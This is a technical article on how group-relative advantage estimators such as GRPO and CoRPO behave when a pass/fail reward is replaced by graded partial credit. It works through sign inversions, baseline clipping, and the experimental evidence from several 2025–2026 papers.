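# How advantage estimators fail when a pass/fail reward is replaced by partial credit

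## How group-relative advantages work and what a pass/fail reward guarantees

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of examples to copy. Developers of large language models apply it after pretraining, when the model learns to predict text. The model writes answers to a prompt, and a program or a second model scores them. An optimizer then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. When the score comes from an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with a known solution or running tests on code, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The check usually returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

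*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang et al., 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for this kind of training. GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With a 0/1 reward, it never reinforces an answer the checker marked wrong. Some developers now use graded rewards, which give wrong answers partial credit. A wrong answer can then score above the average, in which case GRPO makes it more likely.

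### From scores to updates

For a given prompt, a language model assigns a probability π(y) to every possible output y. In this role researchers call the model the policy. A training step begins by sampling a group of G complete outputs, or rollouts, from the policy. Shao and colleagues drew 64 per question; Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, give 4 to 16 as typical. Each rollout receives a reward Rᵢ, and GRPO converts the rewards into advantages:

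Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here μ is the mean of the G rewards and σ is their standard deviation. The optimizer then moves the parameters in the direction

(1/G) Σ Aᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ)

The term ∇log π(yᵢ) is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of rollout i fastest, so a positive advantage raises the rollout's probability and a negative one lowers it. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) stress in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* that all tokens in a rollout share one advantage. The update therefore reinforces an irrelevant preamble along with the correct answer that follows it.

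The full algorithm adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and clipping, which limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy. *When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) explains how clipping depends on the sign of the advantage. If the advantage is positive, the incentive to raise the rollout's probability stops once it reaches 1 + ε times its old value, and if the advantage is negative, the incentive to lower it stops at 1 − ε times its old value.

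A popular variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), omits the division by σ, so its advantage is Rᵢ − μ. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, arguing that dividing by σ gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail, because σ is small there. Since σ is never negative, the two formulas always give an advantage the same sign and differ only in its size.

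### Why subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged

The baseline is the quantity subtracted from the reward, here μ. Subtracting it turns low rewards into penalties but, on average, does not change what the policy is trained to maximize.

Training aims to raise the expected reward J = Σ π(y)R(y), where the sum runs over all outputs. Its gradient is Σ R(y)∇π(y). Because ∇π(y) = π(y)∇log π(y), the gradient equals the average of R(y)∇log π(y) over outputs drawn from the policy, and a group of rollouts gives an estimate of that average. Now subtract from every reward a number b that does not depend on the sampled output. The subtraction contributes

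E[b ∇log π(y)] = b Σ π(y)∇log π(y) = b Σ ∇π(y) = b ∇1 = 0

The last steps hold because the probabilities sum to 1 for any parameter values. The baseline affects only how widely individual gradient estimates scatter around the true gradient.

The group mean does not quite meet the condition, since μ contains Rᵢ itself. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, close the gap in two lines. Let bᵢ be the mean reward of the other G − 1 rollouts. The sum of all rewards is Rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ, and so

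Rᵢ − μ = ((G − 1)/G)(Rᵢ − bᵢ)

The policy samples the other rollouts independently, so bᵢ is a valid baseline for rollout i. Using the group mean instead only multiplies the expected gradient by a constant (7/8 for a group of eight), which a slightly larger learning rate offsets.

Three common practices fall outside the proof:

- Dividing by σ changes the weight of each prompt. With 0/1 rewards and large groups, the division amounts to maximizing 2 arcsin √p instead of the success rate p. Both rise with p, so the direction on a single prompt stays the same, but very easy and very hard prompts count for more.
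- Some trainers keep only groups that contain both correct and incorrect outputs. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that this selection biases the estimate. Groups of two make the effect plain: every surviving group has one success and one failure, so its mean is 0.5 even if the model solves the problem one time in ten.
- Rollouts may come from an older version of the policy. The sum Σ π(y)∇log π(y) vanishes only when the probabilities that weight it are the current policy's own. Without a correction for the mismatch, the baseline alters what the model learns, a problem that *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) examines.

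### What a 0/1 reward guarantees

Suppose that k of the G rollouts are correct and write p = k/G for the pass rate of the group. With rewards of 0 and 1 the mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Substituting both into the GRPO formula gives

- for a correct output, A = (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p)
- for an incorrect output, A = −p/√(p(1 − p)) = −√(p/(1 − p))

Mroueh (2025) derived this closed form in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, with p as the policy's true success probability. Li and colleagues derived it with p as the pass rate of a sampled group.

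In a group of eight outputs with two correct, p = 0.25 and σ = 0.433, so each correct output receives an advantage of √3 ≈ +1.73 and each incorrect one receives −0.58. These advantages sum to zero, since 2 × 1.73 equals 6 × 0.58 up to rounding. Without dividing by σ, the advantages are +0.75 and −0.25. Some code computes σ with G − 1 in the denominator, which gives +1.62 and −0.54 for the same group.

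In a mixed group, where p lies strictly between 0 and 1, every correct output has a positive advantage and every incorrect output has a negative one, because the mean of some zeros and some ones always falls between them. The size of these advantages varies. Mroueh points out that rare successes on hard prompts receive large positive advantages, and rare failures on easy prompts receive large negative ones.

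A pass/fail reward also guarantees that the rewards produce no update in an all-fail group, where every rollout is incorrect. All rewards equal the mean, so every advantage is zero. The same holds when every rollout is correct. (The formula would give 0/0 in both cases, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator.) A KL penalty can still change the parameters, as *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes, but that change does not depend on the answers' scores.

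A group whose answers all pass or all fail gives no training signal, so it can't mislead the model, but it wastes the computation used to generate it. For a model with true success rate p on a prompt, a group of G answers is unanimous with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. At a success rate of 5% and G = 8, that is about 66%, or two thirds of groups. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a dataset of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. The share also grows as a model improves. In a training run on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B, *PAPO* (2026) reports that the fraction of samples with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%.

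These guarantees come from the 0/1 reward and do not hold without it. They were not part of GRPO's original design. Garg and colleagues write that GRPO was first proposed for binary rewards, but Shao and colleagues, who introduced it, scored their outputs with a learned reward model.

### Partial credit and the condition for sign inversion

The case for graded rewards starts with groups in which every answer gets the same reward, which leaves GRPO nothing to compare. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) therefore requires the reward to vary within a group whenever the answers differ in quality. In *OmniVerifier-C1*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formalize the argument for image generation. They split a prompt into K yes/no requirements and compare the fraction that an image satisfies with a binary reward for satisfying all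 of them. If the requirements capture quality exactly, the fraction ranks every pair of unequal images correctly, while the binary reward separates a pair only when one of the images satisfies every requirement. For example, suppose there are two requirements, and 50% of images satisfy neither, 40% satisfy one and 10% satisfy both. By their formula, the binary reward then orders only 31% of the unequal pairs.

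Ranking failures against one another is the benefit. It is also where the trouble comes from, because GRPO turns a ranking into signs.

Let correct outputs earn 1, let p again be the pass rate of the group, and let the failures earn c̄ on average. The group mean is p + (1 − p)c̄. A failure with credit c has a positive advantage exactly when it exceeds that mean:

c > p + (1 − p)c̄

When this happens, an incorrect output receives a positive advantage. This is a sign inversion, as is a negative advantage for a correct output. Garg and colleagues state more generally that a failed rollout is reinforced whenever its reward exceeds the group mean. They expect this to be common early in training and on hard tasks, where most rollouts fail.

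Suppose eight rollouts receive rewards of 1, 1, 0.6, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 2.6/8 = 0.325, so the failure with 0.6 credit gets an advantage of 0.6 − 0.325 = +0.275, or +0.63 after division by σ. Under a binary reward, the same output would have received −0.25 before division. The two correct outputs still have the highest advantages, at +0.675 each before division, and the five outputs with zero reward get −0.325.

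Because partial credits are not negative, the right-hand side of the inequality is at least p, so no inversion can occur while the pass rate is at least as high as the largest partial credit. In the example, raising the number of correct outputs from two to five, with one failure still at 0.6, lifts the mean to 0.7 and lowers the failure's advantage to −0.1. A pass rate this high is sufficient to prevent inversions but not necessary. An inversion in a mixed group also requires failures with different credits, because if they all earn the same credit below 1, none can exceed the mean, however low the pass rate.

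Partial credit entirely removes the protection all-fail groups had against reinforcing failures. When p = 0, the condition becomes c > c̄, so if the failures differ in credit, at least one has above-average credit and gets reinforced.

Division by σ makes this worse when the credits are tiny. If seven of eight failures earn 0 and the eighth earns any positive credit, however small, its normalized advantage is √7 = +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer among seven failures gets under a binary reward. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) analyzes the effect in a recommender system that scores suggestions by the share of people who named them. With 0/1 rewards and groups of eight, the scaling by 1/σ stays within a factor of 1.51 of a constant. With the graded score, a suggestion with one vote out of 40 can get the same advantage as a unanimous choice. One run that combined the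 graded score with division by σ diverged after about 850 steps. A later run on a different model, with a control on length, trained normally, so the paper treats the amplification as a worst case.

The +0.275 in the example is correct, however, if the goal is to maximize the graded reward. The baseline proof holds for any reward, so on average the undivided advantages follow the gradient of expected reward. An output worth 0.6 beats a policy that averages 0.325, so making it more frequent at the expense of typical outputs raises the average. The problem is that average credit differs from the rate of correct answers. The sign of an advantage alone also doesn't determine what the model learns. Subtracting −1 instead of μ would make every advantage positive without changing the expected gradient. Signs matter more in a real update, which uses only a handful of rollouts and clips positive and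 negative advantages differently.

### Sign inversion and order inversion

In the example with eight outputs, the reward ranks the outputs properly, since both correct answers score above the failed one that received 0.6. The advantages have the wrong signs only because the baseline is too low. Any baseline between 0.6 and 1 would correct them. Garg and colleagues rely on this when they clip the baseline so that it never falls below a fixed correctness threshold.

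An order inversion, where a wrong answer scores higher than a correct one, is a defect of the reward. Suppose a judge gives 0.7 to a fluent wrong answer and 0.5 to a terse correct one. The mean is 0.6, so the wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.1 and the correct one gets −0.1. Changing the baseline can't fix this, because subtracting the same number from both rewards keeps the wrong answer ahead. Dividing by σ or replacing the rewards with their ranks also preserves the order.

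When the baseline is the group mean, an order inversion, in which a wrong answer outscores a correct one, always produces a sign inversion in the same group. If the wrong answer scores above the mean, its advantage is positive. Otherwise, the correct answer scores below the mean and its advantage is negative. A sign inversion can occur without an order inversion, as the group of eight shows.

A correct output can get a negative advantage, a sign inversion, even when the reward ranks the outputs correctly. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that this can happen when a reward mixes correctness with other qualities, because correct outputs then no longer all earn 1. For example, if a group of four correct answers earns 1, 1, 1 and 0.7, with the last marked down for formatting, subtracting the mean of 0.925 gives the fourth answer an advantage of −0.225.

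A binary reward rules out both kinds of inversion only if its labels are correct. *TRUER* (2026) describes training without an answer key, where the majority answer among the rollouts is treated as correct. In its example, 18 of 32 rollouts share a wrong answer, 10 give the correct one and 4 give other wrong answers. The 18 rollouts receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0. By the closed form, each of the 18 wrong answers then has an advantage of +0.88, and each of the 10 correct answers has an advantage of −1.13.

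## A code verifier trained on a four-level reward

In November 2025, Anisha Garg and Ganesh Venkatesh of the AI chip maker Cerebras Systems reported that GRPO was reinforcing wrong answers in one of their training runs. They extended the work with four more co-authors in March 2026 and retitled it *CoRPO*.

### The task and its reward

Garg and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model with 8 billion parameters, to judge other models' answers. This verifier receives a programming question and two candidate solutions, one correct and one incorrect. It reasons step by step and then rates each solution −2, −1, 1 or 2, where −2 means "very confident that it is incorrect" and 2 means "very confident that it is correct". The questions come from Codeforces and LeetCode, and Qwen3-8B itself wrote the candidate solutions. A solution counts as correct only if it passes every supplied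 test. The team trained a separate verifier on math problems in the same way.

The reward depends on the margin, which is the correct solution's rating minus the incorrect one's. A verdict earns 1 if it puts the correct solution well ahead, for example by 3, and 0.5 if the lead is smaller. A verdict that prefers the incorrect solution earns −1 at a margin of −2, and −2 at a margin of −3. A failed rollout in this task is therefore a verdict with a negative reward.

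Garg and colleagues show one such failure. The first of two solutions is correct, but the model judges its binary search flawed and rates it −1. It judges the second solution's logic sound, though perhaps too slow, and rates it 1. The margin is −2, so the reward is −1. The group's mean reward is −1.125, so GRPO gives the wrong verdict an advantage of −1 − (−1.125) = +0.125.

A group of eight with a mean reward of −1.125 has a total reward of −9. The simplest such group has seven verdicts at −1 and one at −2. GRPO would reinforce the seven wrong verdicts at −1, giving each an advantage of +0.125, and penalize only the most confident mistake, with −0.875. A group with one verdict at 1, four at −1 and three at −2 has the same mean. The correct verdict then gets +2.125, but the four verdicts at −1 still get +0.125 each.

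With these four rewards, GRPO can reinforce a failure only when the group mean is below −1. Compared with a group in which every reward is −1, each −2 lowers the total by 1, each 1 raises it by 2, and each 0.5 raises it by 1.5. A single confident correct verdict therefore prevents an inversion unless at least three other rollouts earn −2. Inversions can occur only on prompts where the model is usually wrong and often confident.

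Garg and Venkatesh found that in a batch of 64 prompts with 8 rollouts each, 18% of the rollouts (about 92 of 512) were failures with a positive advantage. At least one rollout in each affected group must fall below the mean, so a group can contain at most seven of these failures, and they must have come from at least 13 prompts.

The March version gives the same 18% but no batch size. By then the team had replaced a rating scale from 0 to 10 with the four ratings described above. That should have changed the percentage, because a finer scale spreads failures over more values and gives more of them a chance to score above the mean. An identical result would be a coincidence, so the March figure was probably carried over from the earlier setup. It is good evidence that inversions can be common, but it doesn't measure how common they are with the rewards 1, 0.5, −1 and −2.

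### How CoRPO clips the baseline

The proposed remedy, Correctness-Relative Policy Optimization (CoRPO), changes one step of the calculation:

1. The developer chooses a correctness threshold T, the lowest reward at which an output counts as correct.
2. The trainer computes the group mean μ, as in GRPO.
3. It takes the larger of the two as the baseline, b = max(T, μ).
4. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus b.

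In the printed example, T is 0, so the baseline rises from −1.125 to 0 and the wrong verdict's advantage falls from +0.125 to −1. A failure with a reward of −2 would get an advantage of −2.

While the group mean is below T, every failure gets a negative advantage proportional to its shortfall, and every output above T gets a positive one. Garg and colleagues call this the correctness-seeking regime. Once the mean reaches T, the quality-seeking regime begins, in which CoRPO gives the same advantages as GRPO and correct outputs compete with one another. The pass rate at which a prompt moves between regimes depends on the rewards. If correct verdicts earn 1 and failures −1, the mean reaches 0 at a pass rate of 50%. If they earn 0.5 and −2, it reaches 0 at 80%.

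CoRPO prevents sign inversions in only one direction. If six verdicts earn 1, one earns 0.5 and one earns −1, the mean is 0.69. This is above the threshold, so it becomes the baseline, and the verdict that earned 0.5 gets an advantage of −0.19 even though it is correct. Garg and colleagues intend this, and say they let the baseline rise with the group to push the model from acceptable answers to better ones.

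The paper also tests a static variant that keeps the baseline at T throughout and so never penalizes a correct verdict. It objects that this puts no competitive pressure on correct solutions. However, when T is 0, a reward of 1 still produces twice the advantage of a reward of 0.5.

The March version gives two criteria for choosing the threshold T. It should be near the score that would separate right from wrong answers if the reward were well calibrated. It should also be at or slightly above the model's expected reward on prompts of medium difficulty, so that clipping affects medium and hard prompts but not most easy ones. These criteria conflict when the model is weak, because its expected reward on medium prompts may be far below any sensible cutoff for correctness. Setting T at the cutoff then makes large penalties the normal outcome.

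Requiring the right signs doesn't determine the threshold T either. With rewards of 1, 0.5, −1 and −2, any T between −1 and 0.5 gives failures negative advantages and correct verdicts positive ones while the clip is active. But at T = −0.9, a mild failure (reward −1) gets −0.1 and a narrow success (reward 0.5) gets +1.4, while at T = 0.4 they get −1.4 and +0.1. T therefore determines whether the model learns on hard prompts mainly from its rare successes or from its many failures.

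### What the experiments found

The earlier experiments, which used the 0-to-10 ratings, compared models trained on code with GRPO, the static baseline and CoRPO. They measured pass@16, the percentage of test items on which at least one of 16 sampled verdicts is right. The March version reports test sets of 196 coding items and 157 math items. The earlier percentages are consistent with those totals, since the coding results fit subsets of 101 and 95 items and the math results fit subsets of 87 and 70. The results for pairs of two correct or two incorrect solutions fit sets of 48 and 50 items, or multiples of these.

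| Test, after training on code | Items (inferred) | GRPO | Static | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, first solution correct | 101 | 87.1 | 80.2 | 83.2 |
| Code, second solution correct | 95 | 86.3 | 89.5 | 86.3 |
| Code, both incorrect | 50 | 50.0 | 64.0 | 56.0 |
| Code, both correct | 48 | 89.6 | 93.7 | 95.8 |
| Math, first solution correct | 87 | 79.3 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Math, second solution correct | 70 | 81.4 | 87.1 | 81.4 |

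The top two rows show the task the model trained on, where GRPO solved slightly more items (170) than either alternative (166 each). The other four rows are out-of-domain tests. CoRPO solved three more items than GRPO on each of the two coding sets and two more out of 157 on math, a gain of 1.3 points. With accuracy near 80%, the standard error of a score on 157 items is about 3 points, so the math gain is no evidence of a difference. The static baseline did best out of domain, solving 208 items in total, compared with 202 for CoRPO and 194 for GRPO. Garg and Venkatesh suggested that CoRPO's advantages were smaller on average and that they had not tuned the training settings for this.

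After the switch to four ratings, the March version again reports that CoRPO transfers better than GRPO. When trained on code, CoRPO beats GRPO on math, and when trained on math, it beats GRPO on code. The test sets are no larger than before, and the paper reports no error bars or repeated runs with different random seeds.

Results with a fixed baseline can vary widely between seeds. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on grade-school math with a 0/1 reward. They compared the group mean, with division by σ, to a fixed baseline that gives every correct answer an advantage of +1 and every incorrect one −1. In groups of eight, five runs with the fixed baseline ended between 82.6% and 93.6% accuracy, while seven runs with the group mean ended between 80.9% and 82.2%. In groups of four, the fixed baseline ranged from 64.6% to 90.1% over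 seven seeds. CoRPO also uses a fixed baseline whenever a group does badly. If its results vary even half as much between seeds, single runs can't establish gains of two to six points.

Pass@16 is also a lenient measure for a verifier. A model that picked one of two solutions by coin flip would be right at least once in 16 tries on practically every item. A model can raise its score by varying its verdicts, which CoRPO may encourage without making any one verdict more reliable. Mean@16, the average share of the 16 verdicts that are right, is closer to the accuracy a user would get from asking once. With the ratings from 0 to 10, CoRPO scored 85% on pass@16 for the trained task but only 37% on mean@16.

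Moving to four ratings raised that 37% to 56% and lowered pass@16 from 85% to 83%. On math, mean@16 rose from 50% to 53%. Garg and colleagues attribute the improvement to larger advantages. When most verdicts in a group receive similar scores on a fine scale, their advantages are close to zero and the updates are tiny. This is plausible, but the comparison changed both the scale on which the model expressed its judgment and the reward computed from that judgment, so the gain might come from the simpler answer format.

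The training curves match the theory better. Negative advantages dominated CoRPO's updates through most of training, so the model learned mainly by suppressing wrong verdicts. The team also grouped correct solutions by how likely the model was to produce them before training, then measured how much training raised their probabilities. GRPO gave larger increases to solutions that were already likely, and this bias grew between steps 110 and 180. CoRPO raised the probabilities of likely and unlikely solutions by roughly the same factor, as a method meant to keep the model exploring should, but this result also comes without repeated runs.

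### Whether a positive advantage for a failure is an error

Garg and colleagues require that a failed rollout never receive a positive learning signal. One objection is that GRPO optimizes the reward it is given, since subtracting the group mean does not change the direction of the average gradient. Garg and colleagues accept that the group mean is unbiased in this sense. If the objection is right, the fault lies in the decision to give a mild failure a higher reward than a severe one.

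The objection goes further than it first appears, because changing the baseline does not stop the model from learning mild failures. Take a model that produces three kinds of verdict: correct ones 10% of the time, mild failures 30% and severe failures 60%, with rewards of 1, −1 and −2. Its expected reward is −1.4. Suppose training adjusts one score for each kind, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The average update to each score is then the kind's probability times the difference between its reward and −1.4:

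- correct: 0.1 × 2.4 = +0.24
- mild failure: 0.3 × 0.4 = +0.12
- severe failure: 0.6 × (−0.6) = −0.36

A fixed baseline of 0 gives every sampled failure a negative advantage, yet the average updates are the same three numbers. Each sampled mild failure lowers its own score. But severe failures are twice as common here and carry twice the penalty, and whenever an update makes them less likely, the probability they lose goes to the other two kinds of output. Mild failures therefore end up more likely than before, even though they never receive a positive advantage.

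CoRPO's clipped baseline behaves almost the same way. It depends on a given rollout only through that rollout's 1/G share of the group mean. If the trainer used the mean of the other rollouts instead, the baseline would be independent of the rollout, and clipping it at any threshold would add no bias to the gradient. With the usual mean and groups of eight, an extra 1 point of reward raises a rollout's own advantage by 1 when the clip is active and by 7/8 when it is not. On average, CoRPO therefore follows a slightly stretched version of the same reward that ranks outputs in the same order. The clip makes individual advantages very biased estimates of how much better than average an output is, but it barely changes what the policy is trained to maximize.

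Garg and colleagues defend the bias in individual advantages by arguing that overestimates do more harm than underestimates. With a handful of rollouts, the group mean is below the true expected reward about half the time, and all advantages in the group are then too high. They argue that this makes the model commit too early to whatever it happened to sample, whereas advantages that are too low keep it exploring. They cite theoretical work by Mei and colleagues, in which a baseline mainly controls how aggressive the updates are, and experiments by Zhu and colleagues, in which training only by penalizing wrong answers improved pass@k across the whole range of k. Their argument is about the path that training takes, so it can't be refuted by analyzing the average gradient. A real run consists of a limited number of noisy steps, and two methods with the same average gradient can end in different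 places.

Their other defense is that they propose the guarantee for tasks where correctness is objective but the reward is not calibrated, as when a language model grades answers on a scale. Such a reward is ordinal, meaning it ranks answers without measuring how much better one is than another. The average of ordinal scores has no clear meaning, so an output can beat it without achieving anything. In the printed example, the mean is below −1 only because the designers assigned −2 to confident mistakes.

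This is a good reason to distrust expected graded reward as a goal, but a weaker reason to clip the baseline, since clipping barely changes that goal. A developer who doesn't want the model to trade severe failures for mild ones would have to give both the same reward, which would remove the information that partial credit was meant to add.

### Groups in which every answer fails

With graded rewards, when every rollout in a group fails, GRPO reinforces the least bad ones, while CoRPO makes all of them less likely. The group contains no correct answer to gain the probability that the failures lose, so it may seem that the model can't learn anything useful from CoRPO's update.

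Nie and colleagues prove that it can, for a 0/1 reward and a fixed baseline. Let p be the probability of a correct answer, and give each failure an advantage of −c. Averaged over samples, the update from all-fail groups is

c(1 − p)ᴳ⁻¹ ∇p

which points in the direction that raises p. The reason is that probabilities sum to 1. Pushing down sampled failures lowers the total probability of failing, on average, and the probability of success must rise by the same amount. At a success rate of 5% with groups of eight and c = 1, the factor in front of ∇p is about 0.70. Over all groups it is 2, so about a third of the average update comes from groups without a single success.

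In their experiments with groups of four, the fixed baseline averaged 73.8% accuracy, against 28.4% for the group mean and 25.5% for the untrained model. In one logged run with the group mean, 69% of groups were unanimous, so the model learned nothing from them. With groups of eight, the gap shrank to 85.8% against 81.7%. Sign inversions can't occur under a 0/1 reward with correct labels, so these gains didn't come from removing them. CoRPO's gains could have the same source, and comparing CoRPO with GRPO on graded rewards wouldn't show which explanation is correct.

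The theorem also applies to graded rewards, but the model learns something different. With T = 0 and rewards of −1 and −2 for failures, the average update from all-fail groups lowers q₁ + 2q₂, where q₁ is the probability of a mild failure and q₂ the probability of a severe one. The model can lower this sum by producing more correct verdicts, but also by replacing severe failures with mild ones.

In the March experiments, Garg and colleagues discarded every group whose rewards were all equal, a common filter that takes no training signal from GRPO. But it prevents CoRPO from learning from groups in which every verdict failed to the same degree. Those groups would have made the model's most consistent failures less likely. An earlier test suggests the loss is small, at least for a related filter that left out the easiest and hardest problems. That filter raised CoRPO's pass@16 by one to three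 points and changed its mean@16 by no more than three points in either direction.

A threshold above the group mean also shrinks the advantage of rare successes. If one verdict in eight earns 1 and the rest earn −1, the mean is −0.75, so GRPO gives the success +1.75, while CoRPO with T = 0 gives it +1. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* argues that small groups already underweight rare correct answers on hard prompts, in which case CoRPO would make the problem worse. The paper tests this argument on 50 prompts from each of two math datasets, all of which a 4-billion-parameter model had solved in exactly one of eight attempts, by examining 128 attempts per prompt. On 24 prompts from one dataset and 15 from the other, the model succeeded less than one time in eight, so the advantage computed from the group of eight had been too small. On the remaining 26 and 35 prompts, its success rate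 was one in eight or higher, and the advantage had been about right or too large. These counts don't show that rare successes are usually underweighted, and they leave open whether CoRPO's smaller advantage is a problem.

### What the guarantee covers

CoRPO guarantees a negative advantage only for outputs whose reward is below the threshold. If a judge gives a wrong answer 0.7 and the threshold is 0.5, CoRPO reinforces the wrong answer whenever the group mean is below 0.7. The code verifier task favored CoRPO in this respect, because the reward came from known labels and always scored a verdict with the right preference above one with the wrong one.

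Even there, "correct" means only that the verifier's margin is positive, which is all the reward was designed to encourage. A verifier that rates the correct solution 2 and the incorrect one 1 has a positive margin, even though it rates both as correct. The team mixed in some training examples with a single solution to keep the absolute level of the ratings stable, presumably because the paired examples can't.

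Later steps in the training code can also break the guarantee. *MGE-PO* (2026), a method that adjusts advantages according to the model's uncertainty, adds a correction to incorrect rollouts that is never positive. When the trainer then subtracts the batch average, incorrect rollouts with a milder correction than average end up above zero. The same would happen to CoRPO. In the group with seven verdicts at −1 and one at −2, subtracting the average of CoRPO's advantages would turn the seven −1s into +0.125, the same value GRPO assigns them. Whether the guarantee holds therefore depends on the final advantage that multiplies the gradient.

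*Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also requires that failures keep a negative advantage. Its method strengthens or softens the penalty on each wrong answer, but limits the change to 1/κ of the original advantage, with κ greater than 1. If κ is 2, an advantage of −0.6 can rise no higher than −0.3. The proof assumes that the original advantage is negative, but in an all-fail group with a 0/1 reward it is zero. The paper therefore recommends resampling so that training groups contain both correct and incorrect answers.

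Some methods deliberately reinforce parts of failed outputs. A solution can be sound for twenty steps and go wrong at the twenty-first, and a single negative advantage penalizes all of it. *Cliff* (2026) locates the first mistake in an incorrect rollout, keeps the negative advantage for the tokens from that point onward, and gives the tokens before it a higher advantage. A parameter sets how strongly it reinforces the valid part. This is compatible with the reasoning behind CoRPO if applied to steps instead of whole outputs, but it requires a reliable way to find the mistake.

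*OpenSearch-VL* (2026), a recipe for training agents that search using text and images, makes nearly the opposite choice to CoRPO's for whole rollouts. Some rollouts end early because of a fatal error, though their first steps may have been good. If such a rollout scores below the group average, the trainer sets its advantage to zero instead of penalizing it. A rollout that scores above the average keeps its positive advantage. In the reported data, 91.8% of fatal rollouts fell below the average and 8.2% kept a positive advantage. The paper argues that those 8.2% scored in the same range as competitive rollouts without a fatal error, so their early steps are worth learning.

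It also acknowledges that the clamp introduces a positive bias. The clamp raises only the failed rollouts, so it changes the average gradient and can't be justified as a baseline, unlike CoRPO's shift, which subtracts the same number from every rollout in the group. The clamp weakens the policy's incentive to avoid fatal errors, but it keeps the policy from unlearning the steps that preceded them.

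## Half credit for satisfying one of two constraints

A prompt may ask for an answer that starts with a verb and contains exactly 13 numbers. A checker can give 0.5 for each constraint met, or 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. The half-credit reward has no order inversion, because an answer that meets both constraints always outscores one that meets only one. But *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) showed that half credit can still keep a model from learning the harder constraint.

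Under half credit, the group's mean reward is half the sum of the two constraints' success rates. If 60% of the answers start with a verb and 5% contain 13 numbers, the mean is 0.325. An answer that meets only one constraint then gets an advantage of +0.175 before division by σ. This is a sign inversion, because the advantage is positive even though the answer fails the full task. These inversions stop when the two rates add up to more than 100%.

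### Why a common mediocre answer outruns a rare correct one

As in the earlier softmax calculation for the code verifier, each output's score grows on average at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. The correct verdict's score grew fastest in that case, but if the correct output is rare enough, another output's score grows faster.

Shang and colleagues use rewards of 1 for the correct output, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for the rest. Suppose the policy produces the correct output 1% of the time, the mediocre one 30% of the time, and one of three bad outputs the remaining 69% of the time. The mean reward is 0.01 + 0.24 − 0.69 = −0.44.

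| Output | Probability | Advantage | Growth rate of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.01 | +1.44 | +0.0144 |
| Mediocre | 0.30 | +1.24 | +0.372 |
| Each bad output | 0.23 | −0.56 | −0.129 |

The correct output has the highest advantage, but the mediocre output's score grows 26 times faster. The correct output even becomes less likely at first, because an output's probability rises only if its score grows faster than the probability-weighted average of all the scores, which here grows at 0.023.

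As the mediocre output's probability approaches 1, the mean reward approaches 0.8 and the correct output's advantage shrinks toward 0.2. If the correct output's probability has fallen to 0.5% by then, its score grows at a rate of only about 0.001, and the policy stalls. If the mediocre output had earned −1 instead, the mean reward would have started at −0.98. Only the correct output would have had a positive advantage, and its probability would have risen from the first step.

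Clipping the baseline, CoRPO's way of denying credit to failures, would not prevent this, since it leaves the average update almost unchanged.

GRPO uses sampled groups, so the number of answers of each kind replaces the probability of that kind. Suppose that in a group of 96, one answer meets both constraints, 48 meet only the easy one and 47 meet neither. With half credit, the fully correct answer gets an advantage of +2.84 after division by σ, and each half-correct answer gets +0.92, for a total of +44 across all 48. With the all-or-nothing reward, the fully correct answer gets +9.75 and each of the other 95 gets −0.10.

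Shang and colleagues simulated policies with five possible outputs. The mediocre output started at 50% and the correct one at 5%, 10% or 15%. By the same rule, the mediocre output's score initially grows 8, 3.9 and 2.5 times as fast as the correct one's, respectively. In the simulations, the policy first concentrated on the mediocre output and stagnated there. It stagnated longer when the correct output started out rarer. When the mediocre output received a reward of −1, the policy moved directly to the correct one. Sampled gradients gave similar results.

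### How long the delay can last

Shang and colleagues also prove that the delay has no upper limit. They compare two runs from the same starting point, one that gives the mediocre output its true reward and one that gives it the minimum reward. For any time T, the first run takes at least T longer to come close to the best reward if the correct output is rare enough at the start.

The proof assumes a single prompt, a finite list of outputs, exact gradients and infinitesimally small steps. The policy is a linear softmax, in which each output's score is the inner product of its fixed feature vector with the parameters. The feature vectors are orthonormal, so reinforcing one output does not directly change another's score.

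The theorem's starting conditions are much narrower than the simulations'. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the theorem requires the bad outputs to start with between 4% and 8% of the probability, and the correct output with less than about one in a million. The mediocre output therefore starts above 92%, and only the simulations cover policies that favor it less strongly.

The guaranteed delay also grows slowly as the correct output becomes rarer. If π is the correct output's starting probability, the first run needs time at least proportional to π^(−14/13), and the second needs time at most proportional to 1/π. The ratio of these bounds rises only tenfold when π falls by a factor of ten trillion. With the constants filled in for the same rewards and a target within 0.1 of the best reward, the lower bound on the first run exceeds the upper bound on the second only if π is below about 10⁻⁷⁸.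 The true times may lie much further apart than the bounds, but the theorem can't be used to predict how long a real run would stall.

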